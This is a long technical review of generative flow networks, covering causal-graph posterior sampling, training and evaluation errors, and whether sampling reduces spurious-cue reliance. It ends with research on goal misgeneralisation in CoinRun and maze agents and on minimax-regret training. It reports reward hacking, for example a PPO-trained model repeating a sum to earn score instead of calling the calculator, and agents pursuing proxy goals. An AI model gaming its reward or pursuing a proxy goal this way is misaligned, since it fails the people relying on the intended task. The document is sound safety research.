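For the empty graph and $E \to S$, both sides of the condition equal 0.8 ($4 \times 1 \times 0.2$ and $2 \times 0.4 \times 1$). The condition uses only the ratio of the scores of two neighbouring graphs. With the usual scoring rules, a new arrow into a variable changes only that variable's contribution to the score, so calculating this ratio takes little computation even in a large graph.

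A graph specifies which variables affect which others, but not how strongly. *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, 2023) uses a single GFlowNet to sample both the graph and its parameters. These parameters are usually continuous. *A Theory of Continuous Generative Flow Networks* (Lahlou, Deleu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the balance conditions still give correct sampling in continuous spaces if every region is reachable and the number of steps is bounded.

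### How close the sampled graphs came to the posterior

The standard alternative is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves from graph to graph by adding or removing arrows and can take a long time to get from one group of good graphs to another. DAG-GFlowNet builds each sample from scratch, so its samples are independent, but it has to learn the whole policy first.

With five variables, Deleu and colleagues could compute the exact posterior by scoring all 29,281 graphs. They did this for 20 randomly generated networks, with 100 observations from each. DAG-GFlowNet's probabilities for individual arrows and for longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. With 20 variables, they could not compute the exact posterior, so they compared the sampled graphs with the graph that had generated the data. DAG-GFlowNet was competitive with the MCMC methods and the other baselines.

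They then used measurements of 11 proteins in 853 human immune cells. The reference was a 17-arrow graph published by the biologists who collected the data. Distance in this table is the number of arrows one must add, remove or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the reference. AUROC measures how well a method ranks the reference's arrows above all others.

| Method | Average arrows | Average distance | AUROC |
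|---|---|---|---|
| MC³ (MCMC) | 11.0 | 22.7 | 0.508 |
| Gadget (MCMC) | 10.6 | 21.8 | 0.479 |
| Bootstrap GES | 11.1 | 23.1 | 0.548 |
| Bootstrap PC | 7.8 | 20.7 | 0.520 |
| DiBS (variational) | 12.6 | 23.3 | 0.518 |
| BCD Nets (variational) | 4.1 | 18.1 | 0.510 |
| DAG-GFlowNet | 11.3 | 22.9 | 0.541 |

The two bootstrap methods repeatedly search for a single good graph on resampled data, and the variational methods fit a simpler distribution to the posterior. None of the seven methods had an AUROC much above 0.5, the score expected from guessing. The distances favour methods that draw few arrows, since an empty graph would score 17, which is better than any of the seven. Deleu and colleagues also caution that the reference may not be a realistic or complete picture of the cell. This test therefore gives little reason to prefer any of the methods.

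DAG-GFlowNet kept alternative graphs. Its samples covered several equivalence classes, as the MCMC methods' samples did, and often included different graphs from the same class.

A larger dataset of 5,400 measurements included experiments in which the biologists had perturbed particular proteins. Earlier researchers had computed the exact posterior probability of each arrow for these data, which gave an AUROC of 0.816. DAG-GFlowNet reached 0.700 and MC³ 0.665. The data therefore contained a good deal of information about the reference graph, and DAG-GFlowNet recovered only part of it.

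Deleu and colleagues report that their method can have difficulty as the dataset grows. One plausible reason is that the graphs' scores move far apart. If each observation favours one graph over its neighbour by a factor of 1.1, then 100 observations favour it by a factor of about 14,000, and 1,000 observations by a factor of more than $10^{41}$. The network would have to learn probabilities across that range.

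### The equivalence with entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to choose actions that earn a high reward. Entropy-regularised versions add a bonus for randomness, so the policy also spreads its choices. If the reward at the end of a trajectory is $\ln R(x)$ and the bonus is the entropy of the trajectories, the best policy produces each trajectory with probability proportional to $R(x)$. When each object can be built in only one way, this is the GFlowNet target.

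The targets differ when an object has several routes. A graph with $k$ arrows has $k!$ routes, one for each order of adding the arrows. Suppose that in the sleep example the network could build the first explanation in two ways and each of the others in one. The entropy-regularised policy would give each route the full weight of its explanation, so the weights would become 8, 4 and 2 and the probabilities about 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The first explanation would look twice as likely as the second only because the network can build it in two ways.

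A GFlowNet avoids this through its backward policy. If that policy gives each of the two routes a probability of ½, each route gets a score of 2 and the explanation's total stays at 4. The same correction works in reinforcement learning. Adding $\sum_t \ln P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$ to the reward makes the best policy produce each trajectory with probability proportional to $R(x)\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)$, as trajectory balance requires.

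In 2022 Whitammer and colleagues wrote that GFlowNets match entropy-regularised methods only when each object has a single route. Deleu's thesis includes the correction and extends the match to the training losses. Trajectory balance corresponds to the existing algorithm path consistency learning, and detailed balance to soft Q-learning. GFlowNets are therefore hard to defend as a wholly new kind of learning. Their more distinctive contributions are handling multiple routes and using a trained policy to sample from posteriors over structured objects. The Alignment Project, a fund for AI safety research backed by governments, companies and philanthropists, presents reward-proportional sampling as a replacement for "mode-seeking reinforcement learning", a contrast that applies to reinforcement learning that only maximises reward.

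Methods with the same optimum can still give different results in practice. Whitammer and colleagues trained several methods to generate short antimicrobial proteins letter by letter, so there was only one way to build each protein. They took the 100 highest-scoring of each method's 2,048 proteins and measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one into another.

| Method | Average score | Diversity |
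|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet, trajectory balance | 0.85 | 18.4 |
| GFlowNet, flow matching | 0.78 | 12.6 |
| Soft actor-critic | 0.80 | 8.4 |
| Actor-critic with entropy bonus | 0.79 | 7.3 |
| MCMC | 0.75 | 12.6 |

The third and fourth methods are entropy-regularised reinforcement learning. A suitable entropy bonus would give them the same target as the GFlowNets, so their lower diversity must come from the strength of the bonus or from how well they trained. The two GFlowNets certainly had the same target, so the gap between them shows how much the training loss can matter.

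### Explanations that training never visits

The guarantee for trajectory balance requires a loss of zero on every trajectory, but training measures the loss only on the trajectories it samples. Suppose the policy in the sleep example gives the first explanation a probability of 0.998 and each of the others 0.001, and the learned total flow is 4. The log error on the first explanation is $\ln(4 \times 0.998/4) \approx -0.002$, so the loss there is almost zero. If training samples from the policy itself, there is an 82% chance that the next 100 trajectories all lead to this explanation. The recorded loss would then stay near zero, even though the policy gives a total of 0.2% of the probability to explanations that should get 60%.

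Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that makes this dependence explicit. Let $p$ be the distribution that the network samples from and $\pi$ the target. For trajectory balance,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi) + \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p) \le c\,\sqrt{\rho\,\bar{\mathcal{L}}},$$

where $\bar{\mathcal{L}}$ is the average loss on the training trajectories and $c$ is at most 2. The coverage factor $\rho$ compares two shares for each trajectory, its share of the total disagreement between the forward and backward flows and its share of the training samples, and takes the largest ratio. In the example, the second explanation accounts for a third of the disagreement but only a thousandth of the samples, so $\rho$ is about 330. If training sampled the three explanations equally often, $\rho$ would be 1.5. If it never sampled one of them, $\rho$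 would be infinite and the bound would say nothing.

Developers therefore train on a wider range of trajectories than the policy would produce on its own. DAG-GFlowNet takes some steps at random and reuses stored steps from earlier in training. Whitammer and colleagues tested exploration on grids with 4,096 end points, where wide areas with scores as low as 0.001 separate the high-scoring regions near the corners. All their GFlowNets eventually learned the distribution. In a much larger space, random steps may never reach a small isolated region, and the network could then find it only by generalising from the trajectories it was trained on.

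Wider sampling can also cause problems. Atanackovic and Bengio (2024), in *Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks*, unexpectedly found that GFlowNets are sensitive to training on trajectories that their own policy did not generate, although the scores they implicitly learned were robust to such changes. The Alignment Project's statement that reward-proportional sampling prevents mode collapse, the loss of whole groups of good answers, is therefore true of the ideal solution but not of every trained network.

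### Errors that remain after training

Even a network that has visited every region will have some error left. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) shows that an error does more damage when more flow passes through the step where it occurs. If the first step of every trajectory sends 10% of the flow the wrong way, a tenth of all samples can end up in the wrong place. The same error at a step that only 1% of trajectories reach affects one sample in a thousand. The ordinary detailed balance loss counts both errors equally. Giving more weight to steps that lead to fewer possible end points sped up training on two of four benchmarks and made little difference on the other two.

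Some errors come from the network's design, and training can't remove them. Many GFlowNets that build graphs use a graph neural network, which describes each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. Two nodes whose surroundings are indistinguishable under this procedure get the same description. If two possible new edges also get the same description, the policy has to give them equal probability, even when they lead to graphs with different scores.

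da Silva and colleagues tested this on graphs of eight nodes, each connected to three others. One new edge led to a graph with a score of 0.1 and another to a graph with a score of 0.9. The standard network gave each edge a probability of 0.5 from the beginning of training to the end. A modified network that also examined the resulting graphs learned the right probabilities. DAG-GFlowNet probably escapes this particular problem because its nodes stand for named variables, and its network has a separate description for each.

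### Checking the fit

A developer can see such failures directly only when the target distribution is small enough to compute. For larger problems, researchers often count the high-scoring objects a GFlowNet finds or report the average score of the best ones. Another popular measure, accuracy, divides the average score of the samples by the average score under the target distribution and caps the ratio at 100%. In the sleep example, the target average is 3.6. A policy that always returns the first explanation averages 4, so its accuracy is 100% even though it never returns the other two.

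Da Silva and colleagues saw the same thing in their experiments. They trained two GFlowNet variants without requiring the flow at each finished object to equal its score, and proved that these variants can sample from the wrong distribution even at zero loss. Both variants found more high-scoring objects than a sound GFlowNet trained with trajectory balance. When generating sets, both had 100% accuracy and the sound model had 93.7%. When generating multisets, in which items can repeat, both again had 100% and the sound model had 81.4%.

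Their alternative, flow consistency in subgraphs (FCS), checks small groups of objects. Within each group, it rescales the network's probabilities to add up to 1, does the same with the scores, and measures the difference, so it doesn't need the total $Z$. For example, a group might contain the exercise and chance explanations from the first table, where the policy's probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. Their scores of 4 and 2 imply probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33, but the policy's rescaled probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, a difference of 0.28. FCS is the average difference over many random groups. It is zero for a perfect sampler, and only for a perfect sampler if every group has some chance of being selected.

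To compute FCS, a developer needs the probability that the network produces a given object by any route. When there are too many routes to add up, sampling some of them from the backward policy gives an estimate:

$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_B(\cdot \mid x)} \left[ \frac{P_F(\tau)}{P_B(\tau \mid x)} \right].$$

Da Silva and colleagues compared FCS with the true error on two tasks small enough that they could compute the true error. The rank correlation was 0.99 for sets and 0.90 for sequences, and FCS took as little as a thousandth of the computing time. These results are weaker evidence of how well FCS works when the true error can't be computed, which is when a developer would most need it.

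FCS also has a formal guarantee, but it contains a term that grows with the number of objects divided by the size of the groups, so it is weak for large spaces unless the sampler is already very accurate. In practice, the groups come from batches of trajectories sampled by a fixed policy. If that policy rarely reaches some region, FCS will rarely check it and may miss the same explanations that training missed. The Alignment Project still lists efficient evaluation of a GFlowNet's fit among the open problems it wants to fund.

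## Do generative flow networks reduce reliance on spurious correlations?

If the background rule has the best score, a method that maximises the score never returns the animal rule. A well-trained GFlowNet returns the animal rule some of the time, which gives the developer a chance to find it. This is the main reason to expect GFlowNets to help with spurious cues.

The size of the benefit depends on the scores. The score could be, for instance, the posterior from the earlier cow and camel example, where the background rule had a prior of 0.7 and the animal rule 0.3.

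| Training data | A maximiser returns | A sampler returns |
|---|---|---|
| No cow on sand | background rule, always | background rule 70%, animal rule 30% |
| One cow on sand | animal rule, always | background rule 11%, animal rule 89% |

Sampling helps in the first case but does slightly worse than maximising in the second, because it still returns the background rule 11% of the time.

Even in the first case, the right rule is likely to be sampled only if its prior is reasonably high. Ten samples have a 97% chance of including the animal rule if its prior is 0.3, but only a 1% chance if its prior is 0.001. The developer can also lose the rule after sampling it, by taking a majority vote. If the animal rule's prior is 0.3 and eleven sampled rules vote on a cow in the desert, the background rule wins 92% of the time, so the vote relies on the cue more than a single sample does.

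A direct test would train a GFlowNet on data with a known spurious cue, as in Waterbirds, and measure how much its predictions depend on the cue. A brief search found no such study, which is weak evidence that none exists. The evidence below is indirect because it comes from experiments on distribution shift and reasoning that did not control a spurious cue.

### Sampling dropout masks

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Each selection, called a mask, leaves a slightly different network. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *GFlowOut*, use a GFlowNet to choose the masks. For an input $x$ with label $y$, a mask $z$ has the score

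$$R(z) = p(y \mid x, z)\,p(z \mid x),$$

which is the probability that the masked network gives the right label, times the mask's prior probability. The GFlowNet builds the mask layer by layer and trains with the trajectory balance loss. Nobody knows the label at test time, so a second generator learns to imitate the first from the input alone. The final prediction averages over several masks. A variant called ID-GFlowOut uses one distribution of masks for all inputs.

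If a network had one unit for the background and one for the animal, a mask that kept only the animal unit would classify images by the animal. On an image of a cow on grass, it would score as well as a mask that kept only the background unit. But all the masks share the same weights, so if training never produced a unit that recognises animals, no mask can use one.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on randomly rotated images against three other forms of dropout.

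| Accuracy on rotated images | Best other dropout method | ID-GFlowOut | GFlowOut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.7% | 30.6% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.4% | 16.3% | 17.0% |
| MNIST | 66.2% | 70.2% | 66.4% |

GFlowOut leads the older methods by 0.2 to 0.6 points, and the results have no error bars. The four-point gain for ID-GFlowOut on MNIST is larger, but it doesn't recur on the other two datasets.

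A second experiment tested whether networks trained on CIFAR were less sure about photographs of house numbers than about CIFAR images. With CIFAR-10, GFlowOut separated the two kinds of image with an AUROC of 0.955, against 0.935 for a deep ensemble. With CIFAR-100, the two methods scored about the same (0.839 and 0.842). A network could do well on this test and still be confidently wrong about a cow on sand, where both the cow and the sand are familiar.

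The hospital experiment comes closest to testing a natural shortcut. The networks predicted deaths in intensive care from the drugs each patient received in the first 48 hours. They were trained on 4,500 patients from one hospital and tested on 4,018 from another, and prescribing habits may well differ between hospitals. GFlowOut had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.536, compared with 0.528 for the best other dropout method. Liu and colleagues argue that small margins can matter in clinical decisions. But the test data included only 147 deaths, so chance could easily produce a margin of this size, and no one checked which drugs the networks relied on.

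### Reasoning chains from a few examples

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) applies GFlowNets to the text a language model writes before it answers. Let $X$ be a question, $Y$ the known answer and $Z$ a chain of reasoning that links them. The score of a chain is the probability the original language model gives to the whole sequence, $R(Z) = p_{\text{LM}}(XZY)$. With $X$ and $Y$ fixed, sampling in proportion to this score means sampling from the posterior $p_{\text{LM}}(Z \mid X, Y)$.

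The researchers first compared GFlowNet training with reward maximisation on a toy problem. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, had to produce random integers between 0 and 100, and at first it strongly favoured some of them. They then trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reward-maximising algorithm. PPO taught the model to produce valid numbers but left the distribution highly skewed, because every valid number earned the same reward and so nothing pushed probability from one to another. GFlowNet training reduced the divergence from a uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001. So a sampler can restore neglected alternatives when their scores are equal.

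In the low-data test, the model learned to classify film reviews as objective or subjective from 10, 20 or 50 labelled examples. For each new review, the GFlowNet-trained model sampled ten short rationales and chose its label by a vote among the resulting answers. Hu and colleagues also removed two parts of the method, the stock of rationales with which training starts (the seed) and the vote.

| Labelled examples | Supervised fine-tuning | GFlowNet | GFlowNet, no seed | GFlowNet, no seed or vote |
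|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64.3% | 71.4% | 64.7% | 63.9% |
| 20 | 69.1% | 81.1% | 68.7% | 65.9% |
| 50 | 89.7% | 87.7% | 77.0% | 75.4% |

With 10 and 20 examples, the GFlowNet clearly beat supervised fine-tuning, but without the seed it did only about as well as fine-tuning. Removing the vote as well lowered its score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. If averaging over different explanations were the main source of the gain, removing the vote should have had a larger effect. The baselines for this task did not include PPO.

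### Longer sums

In the out-of-distribution test, GPT-J solved sums such as $8 + 7 + 2 + 7$ with a calculator that accepts only two numbers at a time, so the model had to plan the steps. Training used sums of three or four numbers, and the test also included sums of five. The training data contained 1,000 sums with answers and 50 demonstrations with the steps written out, which seeded the GFlowNet's training.

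| Accuracy | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 30.6% | 13.7% | 5.6% |
| GFlowNet, 50 demonstrations | 95.2% | 75.4% | 40.7% |
| GFlowNet, 10 demonstrations | 58.6% | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| GFlowNet, none | 22.6% | 5.8% | 3.4% |

The third row is impressive, and a model that only copied a template for short sums would probably fail on the longer ones. But the GFlowNet without demonstrations (last row) did worse than PPO at every length. PPO normally learns from its own outputs, and if it had no demonstrations here either, the last row is the fairer comparison.

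The scores cast doubt on the usual explanation for the GFlowNet's success, which Hu and colleagues attribute to matching the entire distribution. They say this makes it robust to a faulty score. PPO's model learned to repeat the sum without calling the calculator, which the scoring model rated highly. For $8 + 7 + 2 + 7$, this useless repetition had a log score of $-2.39$ and the correct chain $-11.72$. A model that matched the distribution exactly would therefore produce the repetition $e^{9.33}$, or about 11,000, times as often as the correct chain. It seems more likely that the demonstrations kept training close to valid chains, as the last three rows of the table suggest.

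### FlowRL and reward-maximising training

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, bring the idea to the long reasoning chains of newer language models. Their target gives an answer $y$ to question $x$ a probability

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(\beta\, r(x,y)),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, and $\beta$ is 15. The training loss is a version of trajectory balance. It divides the log-probabilities by the length of the answer, because long chains otherwise make the gradients explode.

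The factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ acts as a prior. Suppose the model can reach the right answer by a sound method or by a shortcut that happens to work on the training questions, and both earn the same reward. If the original model used the shortcut nine times as often as the sound method, the target distribution keeps that ratio.

FlowRL's target is also less distinctive than its name suggests. Zhu and colleagues prove that their objective amounts to maximising the reward plus two terms, the entropy of the policy and the average of $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}$. Together, these terms penalise moving away from the original model. The formula they print for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the reward-maximising baselines, includes the same kind of penalty. Leaving aside practical adjustments, FlowRL and GRPO would share a target if their penalties had the same weight relative to the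 reward.

The experiments used two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model and six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem. REINFORCE++ is another reward-maximising method.

| Accuracy | REINFORCE++ | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, average of six | 31.5% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion parameters, average of six | 27.1% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, AMC 2023 only | 66.7% | 63.4% | 64.5% | 54.5% |
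| 32 billion parameters, AMC 2023 only | 52.7% | 76.4% | 76.9% | 73.8% |

FlowRL had the best average at both sizes and led on three programming benchmarks. On the AMC 2023 competition problems it trailed PPO and GRPO, by nine or ten points with the smaller model. Switching to a sampling objective was not enough by itself to produce the higher averages. FlowRL also reweights answers that an earlier version of the model generated, and in an ablation without this step, its average with the smaller model fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, below all three baselines.

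Zhu and colleagues measured variety by having another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate each set of 16 solutions from 1 (nearly all the same approach) to 5 (no dominant approach). FlowRL scored almost twice as high as PPO, the most varied baseline. Zhu and colleagues also describe a geometry problem on which GRPO applied the same inequality three times and failed, while FlowRL set two sides of a box equal, solved the resulting cubic equation and got the right answer. Trying more approaches evidently helps a model find solutions. But none of these tests contains a cue that works in training and misleads afterwards, so they don't show which of FlowRL's solutions relied on one.

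### Visual reasoning and the claim about reward hacking

Sun, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning*, claim that their GFlowNet method, LaCoT, inherently prevents reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task. LaCoT trains a model to sample rationales for questions about images and scores them much as Hu and colleagues do. To save computation, it calculates the exact score only at every eighth token and interpolates the scores in between.

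The paper doesn't measure reward hacking, since no experiment counts rationales that score highly but are wrong. It does report a different failure, in which the unconstrained model drifted during training towards meaningless text with a high likelihood but a low reward. The researchers solved this by comparing each sampled rationale with a reference written by a stronger model and discarding those that scored too far below it. The filter may well be necessary, but it also removes low-scoring explanations, which a sampler is supposed to keep. If the references all relied on a spurious cue, the filter could discard the intended explanation.

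LaCoT's accuracy gains also depend on how it picks a final answer. It samples several rationales and ranks each answer by its estimated probability across them. The table compares this rule with best-of-N, which picks the answer with the highest score. All rows use the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

| Training and answer rule | MathVista | MathVerse | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.6% | 36.8% | 47.9% |
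| Supervised | 62.7% | 38.7% | 50.6% |
| Supervised, LaCoT's rule | 64.4% | 38.9% | 51.6% |
| LaCoT, best-of-N | 62.2% | 26.5% | 47.3% |
| LaCoT, its own rule | 68.4% | 39.7% or 43.3% | 54.9% |

(The paper gives two different figures for the last MathVerse result.) The headline comparison on MathVista is 68.4% for LaCoT against 62.6% for GRPO, but GRPO did not use the new rule. The supervised model with that rule is a fairer baseline, and against it LaCoT's lead falls from 5.8 points to 4.0. With best-of-N, LaCoT scored below the plain supervised model on all three benchmarks. Sun and colleagues therefore have some evidence that sampling and averaging work well together, as measured by accuracy.

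### Varied outputs and varied hypotheses

Two explanations express different hypotheses about the task only if they lead to different answers on some input. For example, three explanations of why a photograph shows a cow might be "it is standing in a meadow", "there is grass under its feet" and "the setting is a pasture". A measure of textual variety would count these as different because they use different words, but all three fail on a cow in the desert.

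In the film-review experiment, the trained model's most common rationales for subjective reviews were that the review was "about a movie review" (26% of samples) and "about the movie experience" (another 26%). Together with four close variants, these made up 68% of the samples. None of the most frequent rationales mentions an opinion or a feeling. Taken literally, they all support the rule that a text about the film is subjective, which would misclassify a factual statement about the film's length. An example in the visual reasoning paper involves counting the baseballs in a picture of four buckets. Sun and colleagues mark LaCoT's answer as more diverse than GRPO's, although both multiply four buckets by five balls and LaCoT's mainly adds explanation.

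Solutions that use different methods differ more substantially than solutions that are only worded differently, but they can still share the same hypothesis. Two valid proofs of a theorem may have almost no steps in common, yet they agree on every case the theorem covers. Similarly, a set of solutions to a competition problem can score high on diversity even if they all make the same assumption about what the question means.

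Scoring each explanation on a single question adds to the difficulty. In the Bayesian calculation for cows and camels, a rule had to account for the entire training set, so a single cow on sand counted heavily against the background rule. Hu and colleagues score each rationale only on its own question. The rationale "it is standing on grass, so it is a cow" therefore keeps its high score on every photograph of a cow on grass, however many cows on sand appear elsewhere in the data. The cows on sand can influence the rationale only indirectly, through the weights that the model uses for all questions. FlowRL and LaCoT also score one question at a time. ID-GFlowOut is closer to the Bayesian calculation because its score for a mask includes the likelihood of the whole dataset, as a causal graph's score does.

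### An experiment that would settle the question

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, provides a useful template. The agents learn to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical questions with a Python interpreter. In training, the factual questions come with a pair of answer tags. In the test, a mathematical question carries the same tags, and an agent that has learned the cue runs a web search. The paper measures reliance as the difference between worst-group risk and average risk.

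A test of GFlowNets could keep this design and vary how strongly the tags correlate with question type. In the partial version, the tags might appear on 95% of the factual questions and 5% of the mathematical ones. In the complete version, they would appear on all of the factual questions and none of the mathematical ones. Surner and colleagues describe this case as one in which whole groups are missing from training. Here, those groups would be mathematical questions with tags and factual questions without them.

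The comparison needs at least three models with the same starting weights, reward, demonstrations and computing budget. The first would maximise reward alone, the second would maximise reward with a penalty chosen to give it the same target distribution as the GFlowNet, and the third would be the GFlowNet. All three should draw the same number of samples and use the same rule to choose an answer. If the second and third relied on the tags equally little, the low reliance would be due to the target distribution, which can be reached without a GFlowNet.

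Counting tool calls on the conflicting questions doesn't show whether a model that searches on half of them is sampling between two rules or acting at random under one vague rule. To tell these apart, an experiment could have the model write down a rule for choosing tools and then apply that same rule to a hundred questions. The model would search on every tagged mathematical question if its rule were based on the tags, and on none of them if its rule were based on the subject.

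In the partial version, if the GFlowNet helps, it should choose the subject rule more often than the matched baseline, without further labels. In the complete version, it should at least keep producing that rule in some samples, so that a few labelled conflicts can identify it. Repeating the test with starting models that favour the tags to different degrees would show how much of the result comes from the prior.

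## Do these methods help reward models and reinforcement-learning agents?

An agent that runs a web search because a question has certain tags has learned the wrong rule for choosing a tool. Agents can also learn the wrong goal. If two goals earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward doesn't determine which one the agent will pursue in other situations.

### A coin at the end of every level

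In the simple video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on randomly generated levels in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and reaching the end were completely correlated. The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

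This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a different goal that coincided with the intended one in training. The reward was correctly specified, since the agent received it for getting the coin and for nothing else.

"Reach the end" covered more than one hypothesis. The agent was trained with two networks, an actor that picks actions and a critic that predicts future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. To test whether the actor had learned the same goal, the team made the wall permeable. The agent went through it in all 114 runs that reached the wall. Apparently, the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall.

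In one maze experiment, an agent trained to find a yellow line was tested with a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had determined whether the colour or the shape mattered, so it isn't clear which goal is correct.

In CoinRun, placing coins randomly in just 2% of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue the coin in the test. These counterexamples need not cover every position, since *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to reach coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed a piece of cheese at random within one corner region of a maze, agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

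### Learning two candidate rewards

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) used a method much like training for disagreement. The agent first learned from ordinary levels with the coin at the end. It then recorded the first 50 time steps in each of 50 test levels, without receiving any reward. An algorithm called ACE used these recordings and the training data to produce two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin.

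One agent, called "prudent", maximised the average of the candidate rewards. For the other, a person looked at one high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the right reward, and the agent then trained with it on the test levels for 100,000 time steps.

| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Average of both candidate rewards | 65.4% |
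| Coin reward, after one human choice | 71.7% |

The first row shows how often an agent hits the coin by accident. Standard training added less than four points to that rate, possibly because the agent avoided obstacles better. The human choice added 16 points, and in one level the agent turned back for a coin that the standard agent left behind.

The result supports keeping two rewards open, with some reservations. The standard agent had no extra practice on the test levels, and a fairer comparison would have given it the same practice with the "reach the end" reward. Without a score for an agent trained on the true reward in those levels, it is also hard to tell how many of the remaining failures come from the wrong goal. ACE is proprietary to Aligned AI, the company behind the paper, so others will find the result difficult to check.

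### Minimax regret

Another approach keeps one policy but changes how often it trains on each kind of level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is ideal for the proxy goal (such as reaching the end) does badly on the true goal. The aim is to concentrate training on such levels without first having to identify the proxy goal.

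Let $V(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, meaning its total reward with later rewards counting slightly less. The regret is the amount by which this falls short of the best possible return in the same level:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Standard training maximises average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Minimax regret training aims to minimise the policy's highest regret on any level, $\min_\pi \max_\theta G(\pi;\theta)$. In practice, a second algorithm, called the adversary, repeatedly selects levels where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those.

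Suppose a mouse searches mazes for cheese worth 1 point. The cheese is in the top-left corner in 89.9% of the mazes and somewhere else in 0.1%. In the remaining 10%, walls block every route to it. If we ignore the discount for longer routes, two policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Average return | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the corner | 0.899 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to the cheese | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

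The averages are almost equal, so training could easily stop at the corner policy. Maximising the lowest return doesn't distinguish the policies either, because both score 0 in the blocked mazes. Regret does distinguish them, because it compares each policy's return with the best possible return in the same maze. The best possible return in a blocked maze is 0, so neither policy has any regret there. The corner policy has a regret of 1 whenever the cheese is reachable but not in the corner.

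Słowik and Bottou's calibration constants solve the same problem for group DRO when one group, such as the blurred photographs, is hard under every rule.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove two theorems about policies that are within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. In the first, returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, some policy pursues the proxy goal everywhere and still comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best average training return. In deployment, that policy falls short of the best return by more than $\beta C$, where $C$ is the smallest loss that counts as doing badly in a distinguishing level. This theorem shows only that such a policy exists, and the network's inductive bias affects whether training finds it.

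The second theorem concerns minimax regret. A policy that pursues the true goal perfectly in every level has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. Any policy whose maximum regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels it might meet in deployment. This assumes that the agent can see everything relevant about the level and that the adversary finds the worst case. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound also includes the regret that no single policy could avoid.

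### How rare the counterexamples can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory on three small maze tasks, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as reference points. The table's last column gives the approximate share at which standard training began to generalise correctly.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed by standard training |
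|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | reach the cheese | reach the corner | cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | open chests | collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 and 10 | 10% |

Below these shares, the standard agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than become incompetent. The thresholds also depend on how easy the cue is to see. In the dish task, the dish took up six input channels and the cheese one. When each had one channel, even standard training was fairly robust at very low shares.

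The team compared standard training with two kinds of adversary. Robust prioritised level replay (PLR) samples levels from the training distribution, estimates the policy's regret in each and replays those with the highest regret. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to the replayed levels, so it can create many similar versions of a rare useful level. In the main experiments, these edits could move walls or the mouse but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

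Both adversaries require a value for the best possible return in a level. One estimator used the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. The other, an "oracle", calculated the true maximum with a search algorithm written for the task, which would rarely be possible outside simple games.

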